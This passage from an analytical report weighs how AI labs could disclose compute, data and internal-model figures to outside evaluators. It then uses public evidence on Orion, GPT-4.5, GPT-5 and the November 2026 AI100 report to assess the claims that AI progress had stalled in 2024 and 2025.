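| Voluntary reports | Whatever it chooses | The public | Irregular, though Anthropic plans regular updates | Yes |
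| Financial filings | Revenue and research spending, sometimes compute costs | Investors and regulators | At listing, then usually every quarter or half-year | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation for each general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office, on request | Kept up to date for each model | Only a summary of training content |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The public, or the state for internal risks | At release; every three months by default for internal risks | Partly |
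| External audit | Evidence within an agreed scope | The auditor | Usually once per assessment | Often with redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal processes, systems and data | Evaluators inside the company | Continuous | Depends on the agreement |

The EU AI Act is the best legal source of information on individual training runs. Article 53 and Annex XI require developers to document a model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training time and training compute. Article 52 also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. These records could show whether growth in training compute had slowed, but not how many experiments failed or how much compute a company had moved to serving customers.

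California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Under the law, companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This might give officials early notice of a powerful unreleased model, but the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incidents. Neither law requires companies to report research inputs regularly.

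Financial filings have audited totals and carry penalties for false statements. But accounting rules don't require a company to separate final training runs from experiments, and a filing may combine spending on chips, salaries and data in one research figure.

Auditors can see much more than any filing would contain. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, used scores for unreleased models, but the redactions meant that readers had to rely on METR's judgement. A single audit also measures only one period, so it could miss a slowdown that begins soon after the auditors leave.

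Embedded evaluators could follow the same records over time. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index using their own data and have a third party validate it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

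Evaluators with full access to a company's information would not help an outside analyst if they could not publish anything. At a minimum, they would need the right to say publicly whether the company's published figures match its records and whether it has left out a measure that suggests the opposite. Involving several organizations should help, because a company would find it harder to replace all of them than to replace a single critical auditor.

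### Secrecy, security and compromises

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of these data. A breakdown of training compute could show competitors how heavily a laboratory is investing in reinforcement learning, and a list of successful experiments could reveal the methods themselves. Scores for an unreleased model could show thieves that it is worth stealing. Evaluators with broad access would also become targets, so they should probably examine sensitive records on the company's premises and take away only agreed results.

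Quantities are usually less sensitive than methods. Chan and colleagues rate secrecy as a low to moderate problem for measuring compute efficiency, and a smaller one if companies report it as an industry-wide total. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and consider the distribution of compute a promising candidate for this.

Disclosing data one quarter late would protect many short-term plans and hinder diagnosis only slightly. Capability indices take so long to show a slowdown that three-month-old data would often still arrive before outsiders had confirmed it. Companies could keep model scores confidential until release, provided they had already given an evaluator a dated copy.

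Reporting in bands can hide the information an analyst needs. If companies rounded training compute to the nearest factor of two, reported growth of 4x could mean anything from 2x to 8x. Rounding to the nearest factor of 1.25 would narrow this to between 3.2x and 5x. An index that starts at 100 would be better still, because it shows growth accurately without revealing the number of chips.

Industry totals hide differences between companies. If four equally large laboratories each grew their experimental compute 4x a year and one then stopped adding compute, the total would still grow 3.25x the next year. Totals also protect secrets poorly when there are few companies, since each can subtract its own figure. Evaluators can use totals to study a general shortage of chips, but they would need each company's data to explain a slowdown at a single laboratory.

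### A minimum quarterly dataset

The following dataset would cover the main explanations without revealing training methods. Companies would publish one version and give embedded evaluators the detailed records.

| Item | Published version | Version for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by purpose | Index of total compute; shares for pre-training, post-training, experiments, research agents and customers, to the nearest 5 points | Chip-hours by team and project |
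| Efficiency tests | Yearly gain at two or more compute budgets, using fixed tests | Recipes, datasets and training curves |
| Largest training runs | Whether the loss was better than, close to or worse than predicted | Predicted and actual loss |
| Experiments | Index of the number in each size band; share adopted | Results, including failures |
| Data | Indices of spending, quantity and price for text, expert examples and environments | Contracts and inventories |
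| Research staff | Headcount; share of time spent reviewing AI's work and on safety | Time records without names |
| Best internal model | Date staff first had access and scores on fixed tests, after release | The same data immediately |
| Pauses and restrictions | Start and end dates, and the type of work affected | Affected projects and chips |

Each company should begin by publishing at least two years of past data, because a slowdown is visible only in comparison with an earlier rate. It should keep its definitions fixed, or recalculate the old figures when it changes them. It should publish every item each quarter, including the unflattering ones.

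If a laboratory agreed to disclose only two items, the most valuable would be its compute use by purpose and the dated scores of its best internal models. With both, analysts could tell a shortage of research compute from a delay in release, and these are the items outsiders are least able to work out for themselves. Efficiency tests should come next. They would cost more, but without them analysts could still disagree about whether algorithmic progress had slowed at a company that reported plenty of compute and weak internal models.

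## A test case: the claims of 2024 and 2025 that progress had stalled

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that leading AI companies were gaining less than they had hoped from bigger models. The release of GPT-5 nine months later revived the claim that progress had stalled. Later evidence makes it possible to test the explanations people offered at the time, but the companies still haven't published some of the figures needed to choose between them.

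### From Orion to GPT-5

*Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024), a TIME article, describes how the episode began. The Information reported that OpenAI's unreleased model Orion had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. Days later, Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at several companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a strong believer in scaling, said the gains from bigger models had plateaued. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, thought the field had hit the wall he had been warning about since 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "there is no wall". Anthropic said it had seen no departure from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training resources and its performance.

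Many of these people had something at stake. Booth notes that Sutskever's new company had less money and computing power than its rivals, so it would benefit if scale mattered less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would have failed badly if it couldn't produce more powerful models.

On 13 December, Sutskever told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A week later, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 and reported that it solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved under 2%. The released version scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, which was still a big improvement over the earlier models.

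OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer platform that July. GPT-5 followed on 7 August. Marcus responded with an essay titled *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. In November 2025, Sutskever dated the "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025 and said the field was returning to an age of research.

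### Had the data run out?

Marcus suggested there might not be enough fresh data left. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face thought there was a limit to how much a model could learn from text and images. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued more narrowly that high-quality data was scarce in areas such as reasoning and mathematics.

The public figures did not point to a general shortage of training text. Llama 3.1 was trained on only about a sixth of the web text that Epoch AI's estimates imply was usable without repetition, and by April 2025 Meta had trained a model on more than twice as much as Llama 3.1.

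Erdil's claim was more plausible, but the scarcity he described did not hold progress back for long. Models improved especially fast at mathematics and coding after 2024, helped by problems that laboratories generated and checked automatically. Erdil had expected something like this, telling Booth that each tenfold increase in scale requires new innovations and that overall progress need not slow.

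The best evidence for a data constraint came from OpenAI. In a recorded discussion the company published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said that compute had been the main limit on earlier models, but that they were now limited by a shortage of some kinds of data. A lack of the right text may therefore have weakened GPT-4.5, even though the web still had plenty of unused text. OpenAI has not said how much better the model would have been with more of the right text.

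### Had bigger models stopped paying off?

Some people used "diminishing returns" to mean that each further gain took more compute than the last, which scaling laws already predict. Others meant that progress had hit a wall, with models improving less than the laws predict. The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz could therefore be right that extra compute was producing less improvement than before, and Anthropic could also be right that the scaling laws still held.

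Expectations also affected how people judged GPT-4.5. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Booth that GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-4.5 was half a generation later in OpenAI's numbering, which would imply about 10 times as much compute as GPT-4. With the return to compute that Ho and colleagues estimated, a hundredfold increase adds 0.77 units of capability and a tenfold increase adds 0.39. Anyone expecting another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would therefore have been disappointed even if the return to compute had not changed. Sevilla had talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought that some had expected a model that could write a PhD thesis.

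OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-4.5 included these scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU, knowledge in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so there was no sign that larger models had stopped improving. But o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model, easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and coding. Customers had little reason to pay for the larger model unless they valued broad knowledge or its writing style.

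These scores can't show whether GPT-4.5 did as well as the scaling laws predicted, because its data and algorithms also differed from GPT-4o's and the laws predict loss more directly than they predict test scores. The GPT-4.5 team said in the April discussion that the loss had kept improving predictably with scale. Their account contradicts Marcus's claim that new models were falling short of the laws, but OpenAI did not publish the loss curves, so outsiders can't check it.

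### Was the hardware late?

Sevilla argued that a lull between major models was normal. GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3. A model 100 times as large as GPT-4 would need up to a million GPUs, the type of chip used to train most AI models, and no known cluster was that big. The largest, which Elon Musk had built in Memphis, had 100,000.

The arithmetic supports him. If frontier training compute grows 5x a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 34 months, so a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would be due around January 2026. In November 2024, 20 months after GPT-4, the trend implied a training run about 15 times as large as GPT-4's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 16 times Henshall's figure for GPT-4. The hardware was therefore roughly on trend, but nobody could yet test whether another hundredfold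 increase would bring another leap.

Hardware limits are a worse explanation for the modest size of GPT-5. OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled during 2025, and the company had already trained a larger model, GPT-4.5. It could probably have trained another at least as large.

### The change of training method

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. Booth notes that it was reportedly known inside the company as "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that the underlying model was no bigger than GPT-4o. If so, comparing the two models is close to an experiment that increases reinforcement learning and inference compute while keeping the base model the same. The reasoning model did better than GPT-4o on several benchmarks and worse on others.

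The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote about this change with Benedikt Ströbl in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024). *AI scaling myths*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published that June, had argued that developers were running short of good data and that the market favoured smaller models. But unlike Marcus, the three considered it premature to say that model scaling was over. They criticized the press for trusting industry insiders, who had quickly switched from promoting bigger models to promoting extra computation at the time of use. They expected this extra computation to help most with problems that have clear answers, such as coding and mathematics. They also argued that better models would change the economy only slowly, because building useful products takes time.

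The prediction of uneven gains has held up fairly well, since reasoning models sped up progress in mathematics but not on WeirdML. But the claim that AI as a whole was stuck appeared while measured capability was rising unusually fast. Epoch AI's broad index and the time horizon had both begun rising faster before the stall reports appeared. Analysts identified these changes only later, so a reader in November 2024 could not have looked them up.

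Anthropic's and Google's releases were ambiguous at the time. Anthropic had updated Sonnet, its medium-sized model, until it was more capable than Opus, its largest. Google had updated its Pro model but not the larger Ultra. Both companies may have found very large models disappointing, or they may have focused on smaller models because those were cheaper to improve and serve. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it had not abandoned its largest line, but the release doesn't explain why the update took so long.

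### How GPT-5 improved with less training compute

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It inferred this from outside evidence because OpenAI published neither figure. Epoch AI's explanation was that reasoning methods had made post-training far more productive, so OpenAI could get a better model by putting as much compute as was useful into post-training a smaller base model than by pre-training another very large one.

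Post-training had previously used so little compute that even a large increase could leave total training compute lower. Suppose GPT-4.5 took 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training, while GPT-5 started from a base model that took 10. If OpenAI raised post-training tenfold, to 10 units, the total would still fall from 101 to 20.

OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment, but each practice attempt takes more compute with a larger model. A much bigger reinforcement-learning run also needs more environments, more preliminary experiments and more time. OpenAI did not have that time while competitors were releasing models every few months. Epoch AI therefore expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. Once post-training uses about as much compute as pre-training, increasing post-training compute another tenfold must also raise the total.

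If GPT-5 used a fifth of GPT-4.5's training compute, the growth accounting equation of Ho and colleagues would subtract 0.27 units of capability for the reduction. GPT-5 was still more capable, so its algorithmic quality must have risen by more than 0.27 units in just over five months, at least twice the usual rate. An analyst tracking training compute would report a slowdown, while one tracking algorithmic quality, the residual, would report unusually fast progress, although both changes would come from the same decision to allocate compute differently.

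GPT-5 also came out less than four months after OpenAI released o3. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured after April 2024, the frontier would rise about 0.21 units in that time. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.05 units, five times as large. Releasing several models in between had divided that improvement into steps too small to impress people who used each one.

Deployment also contributed to the poor reception. On launch day, a fault in the software that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower versions made the model seem less capable than it was. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, which it soon restored for paying customers. Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Most of the public had therefore never used the models responsible for much of the past year's progress. Someone who judged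 AI by the free version of ChatGPT could easily have thought that little had changed.

The choice of explanation also affected policy. Booth points out that a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and that export controls on chips were also based on the assumption that better AI would need ever more of them. A rule based on training compute becomes less reliable when a smaller run can produce a better model. If analysts had mistaken the change of method for a general stall, however, they might have concluded that such rules were no longer needed.

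### The most likely diagnosis and what is still missing

The evidence best supports the explanation that laboratories changed how they used their compute, though a shortage of some kinds of data may also have contributed. At least for a while, additional compute improved models less when used for further pre-training than when used for reasoning methods, and the gains from reasoning methods more than made up for the smaller base model.

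A laboratory may shift spending from pre-training to post-training even if the return to pre-training hasn't fallen. Suppose an extra $100 million of pre-training adds 2 points to a capability index, as it always has, and a new kind of post-training adds 5 points for the same money. A sensible laboratory would spend its next $100 million on post-training. It would do the same if the return to pre-training had dropped from 2 points to 1. Its public models would look similar in both cases, so GPT-5 can't show whether the return to pre-training had fallen.

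To find out, analysts would need GPT-4.5's predicted and actual losses and the compute that OpenAI spent on each stage of both models. They would also want to know how well GPT-4.5 performs after the same reinforcement learning that GPT-5 received. OpenAI has published none of this, and the industry has become more secretive since. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Data sources and computing resources were among the low-scoring areas. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) adds that frontier labs have stopped reporting their models' parameter counts, which removes another way to estimate training compute.

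### The AI100 report of November 2026

Two years after the first reports about Orion, a panel of experts made a related claim in *AI Goes Mainstream*, published on 10 November 2026. It is the third report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which is based at Stanford University and assesses the field every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel had 12 members and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford.

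The panel identifies data and compute as the limits. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists 12 takeaways, the first of which is that scaling is running into constraints on both, which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin adds that new, high-quality data is scarce and compute is expensive. The panel expects developers to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

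This is a claim about inputs, and the panel does not say that capability has stalled. In its last takeaway, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and warns that the next five could be just as surprising if that pace continues. The claim is therefore compatible with Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual survey that grew out of the same study and found in April that capability was not levelling off. Its chapter *Technical Performance* (2026) records gains during 2025 in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

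The gain on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks. The best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). But OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems in February and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark, so a model should not get close to 100% just by solving problems honestly. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's combined index is better evidence, and the top score on it was above the earlier trend when the AI100 report appeared.

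The panel's claim about data has some support. The largest training set announced for an open model has not grown since April 2025, though scarcity is only one possible reason. Stanford HAI also finds that synthetic data is not replacing real data in pre-training.

The claim about compute is harder to reconcile with current spending. Compute has become more expensive, but laboratories have kept buying more of it, and Stanford HAI reports that training compute has continued to rise. According to Constantin, the panel also thinks that AI "is not yet paying its way", because it found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. If customers agree, the laboratories may struggle to pay for further expansion.

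Longer reasoning wouldn't free developers from a compute shortage either, because it and the reinforcement learning behind it also need a lot of chips.

The panel's forecast of smaller models may also prove premature. GPT-5 was a step in that direction, but Epoch AI expected its successor to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6 Astra that could be used to test this. AI100's own history is also a reason for caution, since Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, notes that the field's insiders underestimated in 2021 how far scaling the Transformer would go.
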